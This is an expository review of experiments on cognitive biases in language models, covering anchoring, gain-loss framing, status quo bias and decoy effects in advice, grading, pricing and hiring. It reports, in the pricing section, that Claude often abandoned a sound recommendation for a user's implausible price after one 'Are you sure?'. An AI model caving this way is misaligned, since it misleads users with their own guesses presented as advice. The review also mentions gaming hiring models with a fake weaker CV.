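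The design makes the index very sensitive to noise when a model is guessing. Each prompt had one main run, and the anchors differed by a factor of only 2.25. If a model's two guesses on a question happen to differ by a factor of 1,000, the index for that question is ln 1,000 / ln 2.25, or 8.5, which alone shifts the average over 50 questions by 0.17. Qwen3-8B knew few of the answers, so guesses that far apart are plausible. The result for gpt-oss-120b is just as uninformative, although its average is near zero. Jhang's data therefore cannot show that small models are more anchored than large ones.

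The stronger models' resistance to anchoring is also less impressive than it looks, because they could recall most of the answers and did not need the anchors. Huang and colleagues had chosen the SynAnchors questions partly because common models in 2025 could not answer them. If GPT-6.1 Sol could recall the answers to 80% of the 50 questions and the anchors had no effect on those, an index of 0.43 on the other 20% would give an overall average of 0.09, which is still inside its interval. The data are therefore consistent with anchoring as strong as in people on the questions where the model had to guess. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, with 70% recalled, an index of about 0.33 is possible by the same calculation.

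Jhang did not exclude questions on the grounds that models knew the answers, but treated the anchoring results for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash as descriptive rather than as formal tests, under a rule fixed in advance. The remaining formal tests, for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b, did not detect a pull from random numbers. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the upper end of the interval is just below 0.10, which Jhang had set as the smallest effect of interest.

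More surprisingly, GPT-6.1 Sol's index was 0.43 (interval 0.30 to 0.56) when the figure was attributed to a reliable source. The index would have been 0.20 if the model had kept its own answer on the 80% of questions it could answer correctly and copied the source on the rest. Unless the main questions were much harder than the trial ones, its answers must have moved towards the wrong figure on some questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort could answer the same share of the trial questions, and its answers barely moved on average. Whether deferring is a mistake depends on the user. Someone quoting a good reference book may well have a better figure than the model, but in this experiment the "reliable" figure was always wrong by a factor of 1.5.

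Jhang also tested whether asking for five weighted estimates instead of one would reduce anchoring. The anchoring index for random numbers fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B and rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b, but both changes could easily be noise. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort had a reduction whose interval excluded zero, and it had almost no anchoring when asked for one estimate.

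Factual questions suit an experiment because their answers are known, but people most need advice on other kinds of questions. Jhang excluded 19 of the 60 two-step questions in SynAnchors because they had no factual answer. These included questions about preferences, bargaining and compensation, where there is no fact to look up and an irrelevant number in the prompt might affect a model's answer more.

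### Earlier scores and suggested prices

Companies and researchers use models to grade essays, code and other models' answers. If the prompt includes a score from an earlier round, the new grade may not be independent of it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested eight models with and without information about an earlier score. All but Llama-3.1-8B gave lower scores when the prompt included it, with intervals for the difference that excluded zero.

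Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest drop, at 0.71 points. Relative to the spread of scores, the drop was largest in Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-4.1, at about 0.7 standard deviations, while it was only 0.18 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.09 in Llama-3.3-70B. These differences are large enough to matter when choosing a grader, but model size doesn't explain them, since the relative drop was much larger in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model than in the 70-billion-parameter one.

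The prompt with the earlier score generally lowered grades further than a third version that used only the framing of a revision. But the prompt with the score also added the rest of a template, so the extra drop cannot be attributed to the number alone. A cleaner test would keep the template fixed and change only the score, from high to low, which would also make it possible to calculate an anchoring index.

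Even modest anchoring can make graders look more reliable than they are. Suppose a second grader gives an earlier score 30% of the weight and its own opinion 70%. If the two graders' own opinions differ by 2 points, their recorded scores will differ by only 1.4. A company that measures quality by how closely its graders agree would see an improvement without gaining any new information. Leaving the earlier score out of the prompt avoids the problem.

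Prices are a harder case because there is often no true value. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* tested several models in one pricing scenario and found an anchoring index of 13% for GPT-4o and 6% for GPT-4.5. The other models gave the same price on every run, whatever the anchor. They appeared completely resistant in this scenario but might not be with a different product.

In a negotiation, the other side chooses the anchor. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) instructed models acting as sellers to use anchoring, and found that it influenced the models buying from them, much as it does people. An opening price carries some information about what the seller hopes to get, so a buyer can reasonably take it into account, but a careful buyer would also allow for the seller's incentive to exaggerate. A person who sends an AI agent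 to buy something would want it to estimate the item's value before it sees the asking price.

A number mentioned earlier in a conversation can still sway a model after it has given sound advice. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) examined conversations in which a user suggests a price and later challenges the model's recommendation. A single "Are you sure?" often led Claude to abandon its recommendation and adopt the suggested price, even when that price was implausible. ChatGPT revised its recommendations more cautiously. The timing of the challenge had a larger effect than any other factor in the study.

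Asking "Are you sure?" pressures the model to change its answer, and the user's earlier suggestion gives it an obvious alternative. This is not anchoring in the strict sense, because the question contains no number. A user's doubt may be a reason to check the calculation, but it does not make an implausible price more plausible. A manager who asks the question out of habit could get their own guess back as expert advice, with a new justification. Starting a new conversation without the suggested price would show whether the model still arrives at it.

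### How the number affects the answer

Anchoring need not change the answer a user sees. In six small open-weight models, Valencia-Clavijo found that anchors mostly shifted the answer probabilities in the expected direction, by amounts that differed widely between models. To check that the anchor itself was responsible, the study divided each prompt into fields and calculated a Banzhaf value for each. This is the average change in the log-probability of an answer when a field is added, taken over every combination of the other fields:

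value of field i = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where n is the number of fields, S runs over all combinations that leave out i, and v is the log-probability. If a prompt has four fields, the program compares eight pairs of prompts for each one. Removing the anchor from one complete prompt would be quicker, but might give a misleading result if the anchor matters only alongside some other field.

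*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) traced the effect inside models using multiple-choice questions in which one option was correct and another matched the anchor. It measured the score of the correct option minus the score of the anchor option. If an anchor reduced this gap from 3 to 1, and the other options had negligible probability, the probability of the correct answer would fall from 95% to 73%. At temperature zero, the model would still choose the correct option, so its answers would not show the shift.

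A language model's components pass numbers to one another, and the study estimated how much each of these connections contributed to that gap. A small set of connections, or circuit, described the effect better than any set of individual components. The connections that mattered for high anchors largely overlapped with those for low anchors, and a circuit found with one kind of anchor worked well for the other. Circuits transferred less well between a base model and the version trained to follow instructions, so a repair designed for one version might fail after further training.

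Huang and colleagues used a different technique, activation patching, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They recorded the model's internal values on a normal prompt, ran a corrupted version, and then restored one recorded value at a time to see how much of the original answer came back. The words "higher" and "lower" and the anchor had an effect mainly in the early layers, which faded by the middle of the model's 32 layers. These words mattered no more than those naming the subject of the question. The model's own reply of "higher" or "lower" hardly mattered, which counts against the idea that anchoring comes from the model keeping its answer consistent with that reply. The analysis covered only ten questions, and the model had already shown anchoring on all of them.

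One explanation for anchoring in people is that they start from the anchor and adjust too little. In 1997, the psychologists Strack and Mussweiler proposed instead that considering an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, and that these facts then shape the estimate. Huang and colleagues see a partial analogy between this second theory and their results. The analogy is loose, because finding that certain words matter in early layers does not show that the model retrieved any facts.

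An anchor probably shifts a model's answer more when the model is uncertain, since a small change in scores matters most when it is nearly undecided. The formula for weighing evidence gives a similar prediction when the number might be informative, because the source gets more weight when the model's own guess is less reliable. Larger models anchored less in SynAnchors, which fits this prediction, but they differ from small ones in many ways besides knowledge. A better test would compare questions within one model, using its answers without an anchor to measure its certainty on each.

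Locating a pathway can show which parts of a model carry a number's influence, and researchers can then test whether weakening those connections reduces that influence. It does not explain why training produced the pathway, or whether relying on it is a mistake in a given case. A model needs some way to use the numbers in its prompt, such as a user's budget or a figure from a registry. If the model uses the same connections for random and reliable numbers, weakening those connections would make it worse at using evidence. A useful fix would have to bring the index for random numbers close to zero without changing the response to reliable ones.

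## Gain-loss framing and other changes of description

Gain-loss framing is meant to change only how the prompt describes the same facts, whereas an anchor adds a number to the prompt. Researchers still test language models with the numbers from Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem.

### The disease problem

The problem offers a choice between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people.

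| Programme | Chance | Survivors | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 | 200 | 400 |
| Gamble, if it succeeds | 1/3 | 600 | 0 |
| Gamble, if it fails | 2/3 | 0 | 600 |

The gain wording uses the survivors column and the loss wording uses the deaths column. Survivors and deaths always add up to 600, so a reader can work out either column from the other. Both wordings describe the same two programmes, with the same outcomes and chances.

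The two programmes also save the same number of people on average, since the gamble's average is 1/3 × 600 = 200. Preferring either is reasonable, but a consistent chooser prefers the same one under both wordings. The tie makes the test very sensitive, because even a slight influence can decide the choice, though options in real decisions are rarely so closely matched.

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory offers an explanation of why people switch. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life saved or lost matters a little less than the one before. As a simple version, suppose saving n people has a value of √n and losing n people has a value of −√n. Saving 200 for certain is then worth 14.1 and the gamble is worth 1/3 × √600, or 8.2, so people choose the certain programme. In the loss wording, losing 400 for certain is worth −20 and the gamble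 is worth −2/3 × √600, or −16.3, so people choose the gamble. The preference reverses because the reference point is everyone dying in the gain wording and everyone living in the loss wording. A model trained on human writing could make the same choices without weighing lives in this way.

### Chances, attributes and the option already in place

The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, in which someone chooses between a sure outcome and a gamble. Attribute framing changes the description of a single feature, such as by giving a treatment's chance of failure instead of its chance of success. Not every such pair is equivalent. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) includes a problem that gives a distance in either miles or minutes, which are equivalent only if the reader knows the speed of travel.

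A prompt can also present one option as the existing arrangement. People tend to favour whatever is already in place, which psychologists call status quo bias. *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025) describes a founding experiment by Samuelson and Zeckhauser, in which 486 students showed the bias in decisions about budgets, investments and jobs.

*Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) isolates the effect of an option already being in place by using three versions of each problem: one where neither option is in place, one where A is, and one where B is. Suppose 60% of people choose A in the neutral version, 75% when A is in place, and 45% when B is. Being in place then raises either option's share by 15 percentage points, separately from a general preference for A. A study that used only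 the version with A in place could not distinguish this effect from that preference.

### Six models, with and without more information

Chandramouli and Gernand applied the numbers of the disease problem to an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. For the outbreak and the storm, the gamble had a one-in-three chance of success. For the fund and the wildfire, the chance was unknown but plausibly between 10% and 50%. At the midpoint of 30%, the gamble would save 180 units on average, slightly fewer than the 200 saved by the certain option, and at 50% it would save 300. The facts do not make either option correct, so only a difference in a model's choices between the wordings counts against it.

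Six models made 11,519 choices in total. The table covers the original wordings and their mirrored versions, with about 120 runs per wording at each number of cards. The gaps are in percentage points, calculated from unrounded figures.

| Model | Safe choices with no cards, gain / loss | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
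| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

With no cards, four of the six gaps were larger than the 50-point gap among Tversky and Kahneman's participants, although the scenarios were different. But none of these models was a frontier model by November 2026, when the study ran, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had thinking switched off. The results therefore apply to older models answering directly, and Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models hardly reacted to this kind of framing.

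The cards appear to solve much of the problem, but they were not neutral. Each scenario had seven cards, covering cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who is affected. In the outbreak scenario, the certain programme would take effect immediately, while the gamble would be delayed by about two weeks and could have unknown side effects. Only the benefits card contained a point in favour of the gamble. With three or four cards available, every model opened the worst-case card in at least 90% of runs.

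Such reasons can shrink the gap even if a model remains just as sensitive to wording. Under gain wording, four of the six models already chose the safe option at least 97% of the time with no cards, so that share could hardly rise further, while the share under loss wording could rise much more. The log-odds of a safe choice, ln(p/(1 − p)), are therefore a better guide than percentages here. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, loss wording reduced the log-odds by about 2.1 both with no cards and with four. A reduction of that size lowers a 97% chance to 80%, but a 99.5% chance only to 96%. The cards seem to have moved Gemini towards the safe option under both wordings without changing the effect of the wording itself.

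GPT-4.1's estimate shrank from 10.1 to 3.7, though values that large are imprecise because it chose the safe option in every gain run. GPT-4o-mini's estimate grew. With four cards, most of them unfavourable to the gamble, it still gambled in about two-thirds of its loss runs. The prompt's format may also have contributed to the drop between no cards and two, because models given cards chose what to read in one turn and answered in the next.

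For comparison, 198 Penn State students answered the four original scenarios and could open up to four cards in each. They chose the safe option in 67% of decisions under gain wording and 56% under loss wording. When they had opened at most one card, the shares were 69% and 49%. When they had opened all four, the shares were 67% and 61%, a gap of 6 percentage points with an interval from −6 to 17.

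The student results cannot show that reading more protects people from framing. In the original scenarios, each topic appeared with only one wording, and the two gain scenarios always came first. The students also chose how much to read, and opened all four cards in 54% of the gain decisions but 34% of the later loss decisions. Tiredness or the choice of topics could account for some of the difference. The students and the models differed more clearly under gain wording. The students chose the gamble about a third of the time, however many cards they had read, while the models with cards chose the safe option at least 96% of the time.

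### Advice about a chance of success or failure

People who ask a chatbot for advice usually describe one action and ask whether to take it, as in the startup question, rather than offer it a matched gamble. Zhang and colleagues wrote 240 such scenarios, 60 in each of four areas: healthcare; finance; education and careers; and legal and consumer matters. They presented each scenario with four different chances of going well (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and in three wordings (gain, loss and neutral), which makes 2,880 prompts.

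The recommendation changed between gain and loss wording in 2,153 of 6,644 comparisons (32.4%). Under loss wording, "uncertain" became "no" in 1,301 comparisons and "yes" became "uncertain" in another 681. Together these make up 92% of the changes, and both are shifts toward caution, as expected from a framing effect. Only 42 comparisons (0.63% of the 6,644) switched directly between "yes" and "no".

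| Model | Recommendation changed | Direct reversal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% |

GPT-4o-mini raises the average considerably. Without it, the rate would be about 27%, still far above the 7.1% disagreement between repeated runs of one wording in the smaller test of three models. In that test, which used 32 of the scenarios and more conversational wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell to 14.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose to 32.0%, reversing their order. The table is good evidence that all seven models were susceptible, but a 10-point difference between two of them is not a reliable basis for choosing one.

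The models also rated the risk of each action from 1 to 5, and loss wording raised these ratings most when success was unlikely. The increase was 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, but only 0.11 when it was 80%. The loss wording states an 80% chance of failure in the first case and a 20% chance in the second. The models may therefore have given too much weight to whichever number the prompt stated, much as they do with an anchor, although the experiment did not test this directly.

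### How bad is a "no" that should have been "uncertain"?

Rare direct reversals are weak evidence that framing has little effect on a model. Suppose a model rates each action from 0 to 100, answers "no" below 40 and "yes" above 60, and is otherwise uncertain. If loss wording lowers every rating by 8 points, a 47 becomes a "no" and a 65 becomes "uncertain", but no rating drops far enough to turn a "yes" into a "no". With ratings spread evenly over the scale, 16% of the answers change and none reverses. If the model had to answer yes or no, with the line at 50, the same shift would reverse 8% of its answers. Few reversals therefore show only that the shift is usually smaller than the uncertain range, and the width of that range depends on how readily a model says it is unsure.

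The damage depends on what the person would do without advice. With the startup, "uncertain" and "no" would probably both leave the $8,000 in the savings account. But in one of the healthcare scenarios, a doctor has already recommended the treatment. A patient who gets the answer "uncertain" might go back to the doctor with questions, while a patient who gets "no" might refuse the treatment. A person with a settlement offer may not get a second chance to accept it.

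In many of these cases "uncertain" is arguably the better answer, since the prompts leave out the user's finances, health and tolerance for risk. If so, a model that answers "no" only because of the wording is more confident than the facts justify. This is a milder fault than telling two people with identical prospects to do opposite things. The explanation accompanying the label may also soften it. Human raters found only a small difference between the gain and loss responses.

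The experiment cannot show which of the two answers the wording distorted. Even the neutral prompts gave the probability of a positive outcome, so they were closer to the gain wording than to a true midpoint.

### Stating both probabilities

A simple way to reduce the framing effect is to give the model the probabilities of both outcomes. Zhang and colleagues replaced the gain or loss sentence with one that gave a 60% probability of a positive outcome and a 40% probability of no positive outcome. The rate of changed recommendations fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, and the difference in the risk rating nearly disappeared.

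That result follows almost entirely from the method, which turns both wordings into the same sentence. The model therefore receives the same prompt twice, and the remaining 6.7% is about what repeated runs produce. The difficult step is recognising probabilities in whatever words users choose, such as default rates, survival figures or "it usually works out", and converting them correctly. The experiment did not test this step because the researchers wrote the probability sentences themselves.

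A sentence that gives both the chance of success and the chance of failure has to put one first, and a model might answer differently depending on which it is. Always using the same order keeps the advice consistent but doesn't show which order gives better advice.

Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping the user's wording and instructing the model to work out both probabilities and base its advice on them, however the user had phrased the outcome. This reduced changes only to 22.8%. A user with no special software can do better by including both figures in the question.

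### Policies that already exist

Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested chatbots for status quo bias in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (*Environmental Research Communications*, autumn 2026). The chatbots said to go ahead with a plan 70% of the time when it was already in place and 34% of the time when it was new, according to the university's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026).

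ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes the design in more detail. In one pair of prompts, a political staffer asks about a plan to stop wind turbines while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. When the same plan is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the chatbot advises keeping it. The study used 24 such dilemmas, covering animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. Each appeared at every trade-off from 1% to 100%, once as a new plan and once as an existing one, for a total of 4,800 prompts per chatbot and 28,800 responses from six chatbots. Another model sorted the responses, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

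The pattern was similar across chatbots, and two newer models from 2026 also showed it. ScholarPeer reports that the odds that a chatbot recommended going ahead were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The overall percentages give a smaller odds ratio of about 4.5 ((0.70/0.30) / (0.34/0.66)). The published figure may come from comparing responses within each dilemma, which usually gives a larger ratio than pooling all the dilemmas.

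Running every trade-off from 1% to 100% gives a more intuitive measure. If a chatbot supports a plan until its downside passes some limit, then supporting 34% of new plans implies a limit of about 34%, and supporting 70% of existing plans implies a limit of about 70%. The chatbot would accept a downside about 36 points larger for a plan already in place. Some preference for existing plans is sensible, because repealing a policy causes disruption and people may have planned around it, but it is hard to believe that disruption justifies so large a difference across all 24 dilemmas.

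A general tendency to answer "no" could produce the same figures without any preference for existing policies. If the prompts about existing plans all asked about repeal, as in the turbine example, the chatbots rejected about 66% of the new plans and up to 70% of the repeals. A model that answered "no" to two-thirds of all questions would produce similar figures. Some models do have this tendency. 404 Media describes a test that asked whether someone was wrong to do something, and then whether the same person was wrong not to do it. The average imbalance between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 in four models. A PsyPost article on what seems to be the same research adds that the models favored inaction in moral dilemmas even when acting might have helped more people.

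According to the University of Waterloo, the chatbots answered "yes" to 70% of existing plans. If the prompts asked whether to continue those plans, a lean towards "no" could not explain this result. Asking about each existing policy twice, once about keeping it and once about repealing it, would distinguish a lean towards "no" from a preference for keeping existing policies.

People show the bias even without a yes-or-no question. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a large, nationally representative sample rated a town layout that favoured walking and cycling over driving. Participants told that the layout was planned rated it lower than those told that it already existed. The difference was larger than the effect of being a cyclist or a regular driver.

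Outside the policy dilemmas, the evidence for the bias in chatbots was weaker. They were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, but this could be sensible advice, since such a user may well have a charger at home and like driving an electric car. Advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the bias. The bias therefore seems to depend on the kind of decision, so the 70% and 34% figures should not be applied to chatbot advice in general.

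### When the model does the framing

In all of these experiments, the user supplied the wording. A model can also change the framing of text it passes on to a person, for instance when it summarises a product review.

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, measured how often summaries change the framing of the original text. They had four small or older models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. For the reviews, the summary's label differed from the original's in 14.5% to 16% of cases with GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and in 34.5% with Phi-3-mini. For the interviews, it differed in 22% to 26% of cases.

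A summary can change a review's label without distorting the review. In an example from the paper, a customer likes a tablet's apps but complains about its storage, battery and speakers, and is returning it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary mentions the customisation and the apps, then the faults and the return. The label changed from neutral to negative, although the summary seems a fair account of an unhappy customer. Mixed reviews can also be close to the boundary between two labels, so a harmless rewording may change the label. Without a comparison, such as how often the label changes between a review and a careful human summary, the rates of label change are closer to an upper limit on distortion than a measurement of it.

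A later version of the study, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), added an experiment on shoppers. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that 70 people read either original reviews or model-written summaries of products such as headsets and radios. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. This is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of 62%, although the university describes it as customers being 32% more likely to buy.

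The researchers chose examples in which the summary changed the framing drastically, such as from negative to positive. The experiment shows that such a summary can change what people say they would buy, which is a concern for shops that display summaries above their reviews, but it does not estimate the effect of a typical summary. In the first version of the study, only 1.4% to 2.2% of the review summaries turned a negative review positive. If only those summaries affected purchases, and each did so by 32 points, the average effect over all summaries would be below 1 point.

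The most common change by far was from positive to neutral, so the models toned down praise more often than they made reviews sound better. Warning them against bias hardly helped. When the prompt told Llama-3-8B-Instruct to be unbiased and preserve the sentiment, 15.2% of its review summaries changed sentiment label, compared with 14.5% without the warning.

### Do the two descriptions really mean the same thing?

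The two wordings of the disease problem are meant to be equivalent, unlike a summary and its source, but they may not be in ordinary English. "200 people are saved" can mean "at least 200", just as someone who says they have $20 in their pocket may have $23. Read the same way, "400 people will die" means "at least 400". The certain programme then saves 200 or more under one wording and 200 or fewer under the other. The gamble saves either everyone or no one, so this ambiguity doesn't affect it.

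Because the two options save the same number of people on average, even a slight suspicion of this kind decides the choice. If a reader thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the certain programme will save 100 more people than stated, it saves 220 on average, which is better than the gamble. With a one-in-five chance of 100 more deaths instead, it saves 180, which is worse. A perfectly rational reader would then prefer the certain programme under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording, which is the pattern that counts as a bias.

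Adding "exactly" to both numbers would test this. Chandramouli and Gernand used the word in only one paraphrase of the outbreak scenario and one of the storm scenario, so their comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

Their cards provide a better test. However the scenario is worded, the benefits card gives the amount the safe option keeps and the worst-case card gives the amount it loses. A model that opens both sees 200 and 400, which rules out the "at least" reading. With four cards allowed, GPT-4o-mini opened both in at least 81% of runs and Llama 4 Maverick in at least 84%, yet their gaps were still 66 and 32 points. The ambiguity cannot explain most of GPT-4o-mini's gap, and it probably explains little of Llama's. The gaps for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o nearly closed. A clearer statement of the facts may have helped, but so may the cards' arguments for the safe option.

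Zhang and colleagues largely avoid this problem, because a 60% chance that something will happen implies a 40% chance that it will not. A different objection to their prompts is that the choice of words can itself be informative. A user who writes about the chance that an investment will not pay off may be worried about it. Suppose half of all users are worried, and that worried users mention failure 60% of the time, while others mention it 20% of the time and everyone else mentions success. Then 75% of users who mention failure are worried, compared with 33% of those who mention success. An adviser who considers a client's risk tolerance therefore has some reason to be more cautious with users who mention failure.

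This defence has some force for a question typed by a user, but much less when the user has copied the figure from a leaflet or a bank's website. It also doesn't explain most of what Zhang and colleagues found. They added an instruction to disregard whether the outcome was phrased positively or negatively, so a model that was only responding to a hint in the phrasing should have stopped doing so. The recommendation still changed in 22.8% of cases, about three times the rate of disagreement between repeated runs.

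In a stricter design, researchers would tell the model that a computer had picked the wording at random, as Jhang did with random anchors. They could also state the user's attitude to risk in both prompts, so that the model would not need to infer it from the wording. Neither step would help with comparisons between existing and new policies, because a policy already in force really does differ from one that is not. Researchers can instead specify the cost of repeal in the prompt and measure how much of the preference for the existing policy remains.

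## Decoys and other irrelevant options

A seller can shift a choice between two products without changing how either is described, by adding a third that hardly anyone would pick. Suppose a shop sells these laptops:

| Laptop | Price | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $400 | 70 |
| B | $600 | 90 |
| Decoy | $650 | 85 |

B is both cheaper and higher in quality than the decoy, so a buyer who cares only about price and quality has no reason to choose the decoy. A is cheaper than the decoy but no higher in quality. Researchers call B the target, because they expect the decoy to make B chosen more often, and A the competitor.

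Under regularity, adding the decoy must not raise B's share. A stricter condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, also requires the odds between A and B to stay the same. These invented results show the difference:

| Menu | A | B | Decoy | Regularity | Same odds between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 50% | 50% | | | |
| Decoy added, result 1 | 48% | 48% | 4% | Holds | Holds |
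| Decoy added, result 2 | 40% | 48% | 12% | Holds | Fails |
| Decoy added, result 3 | 38% | 60% | 2% | Fails | Fails |

Only result 3 is a decoy effect (also called the attraction effect) in the strict sense. Result 2 shows that changing the set of options affects the choice, but B was not chosen more often.

Two other effects can occur when the added option is not clearly worse than any existing one. In the similarity effect, a new option takes its share mainly from the one it resembles. If the shop adds a near-copy of B, the buyers who wanted B may split between the two, leaving A with 50% and the other two with 25% each. This doubles the odds of A over B without anyone behaving strangely, so a change in odds is not always a mistake. In the compromise effect, an option gains share because the new one puts it in the middle. A laptop at $900 with a rating of 98 would make B look like the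 moderate choice. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) describes a well-known case in which sales of Williams-Sonoma's existing bread maker rose after the retailer introduced a larger, more expensive model.

The attraction and compromise effects may have different causes. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) studies a rule that scores options by their rank on each attribute, and finds that it can produce the attraction effect but not the compromise effect. Suppose each laptop gets one point for every rival it beats on price and one for every rival it beats on quality. With only two laptops, A wins on price and B wins on quality, so they tie at 1. With the decoy added, A gets two points for price and none for quality, while B gets one for price and two for quality, so B leads by 3 to 2. Adding the $900 laptop instead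 leaves all three tied at 2. A language model could therefore show one effect without the other.

### Choices between products and between job candidates

Itzhak and colleagues adapted the experiment by Huber and colleagues to frying pans, phones, cars and property, and tested models from before and after they were trained to follow instructions. The decoy was worse than the target on price, quality rating, or both. The table shows how much adding the decoy changed the target's share, in percentage points.

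| Model | Target is the expensive product | Target is the cheap product |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | −15 | −17 |
| DaVinci-002 | −13 | −8 |
| DaVinci-003 | −2 | +8 |
| T5 | +2 | −15 |
| Flan-T5 | −18 | +20 |
| Mistral-7B | +3 | −5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +24 | −3 |

Nine of the 14 figures are negative. Itzhak and colleagues interpret a negative score as a bias in the opposite direction from people's, but choosing at random also produces one. A random chooser picks the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, a drop of 17 points. GPT-3 DaVinci's scores are close to that. Flan-T5's two large scores have opposite signs, as would happen if any third product pushed the model towards the cheap one. Mistral-7B-Instruct shows the clearest attraction effect, with an expensive target, but even that average includes products without a significant effect.

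The results were more consistent in hiring. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo to act as recruiters for six jobs. Each job had two qualifications, which the prompt described as equally important. For a nursing job, the first candidate had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, and the second had six and three. The decoy had two and five, so it was worse than the first candidate on both qualifications but worse than the second on only one.

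The experiment used every order of the candidates because order strongly affected both models. It measured GPT-3.5's choice probabilities directly and sampled GPT-4 Turbo 600 times per condition. The decoy raised the target's chances for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five with GPT-4 Turbo, where the average effect was larger. With that sample size and a choice that was close to even without the decoy, a difference had to be about 7 percentage points to be statistically significant, so the GPT-4 Turbo effects were probably not trivial.

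The mechanical engineer was the exception, but the effect appeared there too when Valkanova and Yordanov gave the decoy the same degree as the target. They then tried decoys with every combination of qualifications. A decoy that was worse than only one candidate generally helped that candidate, whichever of the two it was, while a decoy that was worse than both made little difference. This is good evidence of attraction, since a general reaction to a third candidate would not favor different candidates depending on the decoy. GPT-4 Turbo also showed strong signs of the compromise effect. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the bias.

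An applicant could exploit the decoy effect by submitting a second, weaker CV under another name. The effect could also arise by accident if a recruiter's database still holds an old version of someone's CV and the software passes both versions to the model.

Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, tested several GPT models for similarity, attraction, compromise and repulsion effects. In the repulsion effect, a decoy drives choices away from the target. They found all four effects, although the pattern across decoy positions differed somewhat from the pattern in humans. The set of options also affected the models' responses when they were asked for suggestions or for pros and cons, which is closer to how people use them. Because attraction and repulsion are opposites, knowing that a model reacts to decoys is not enough to predict which option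 a particular decoy would favor.

### A test with new products

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) wrote new choices between printers, televisions and telephone plans to avoid testing a model on experiments from its training data. They gave these choices to 501 people and 501 "digital twins". Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with one participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions and told to answer as that person would.

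The people showed a significant attraction effect, but the twins did not, and their estimate was slightly negative. Neither group showed the usual compromise effect, and the twins were significantly less likely to choose the middle option when the menu made it a compromise.

This result does not show that GPT-4.1 resists decoys. Even without a decoy, the twins chose the target far more often than people did, which left less room for a decoy to increase that share. The twins were also predicting what someone else would choose, which a model might do differently from choosing for a user.

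The same project gives some reason to suspect that testing models on famous experiments exaggerates such effects. In a test of default options, the twins strongly reproduced a well-known result about organ donation, but the human participants did not. In a modified scenario about green energy, the people showed a large default effect and the twins showed no significant one. Peng and colleagues suggest that the organ donation study is better represented in the training data.

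### Ratings of medical articles

Liu and He (2024) tested for decoy effects in credibility ratings in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*. Nine models and 540 crowd workers rated articles about three COVID-19 treatments on a five-point scale. The target article contained misinformation but looked fairly credible, and the decoy was more obviously false. In the control condition, the models saw a randomly selected article instead of the decoy.

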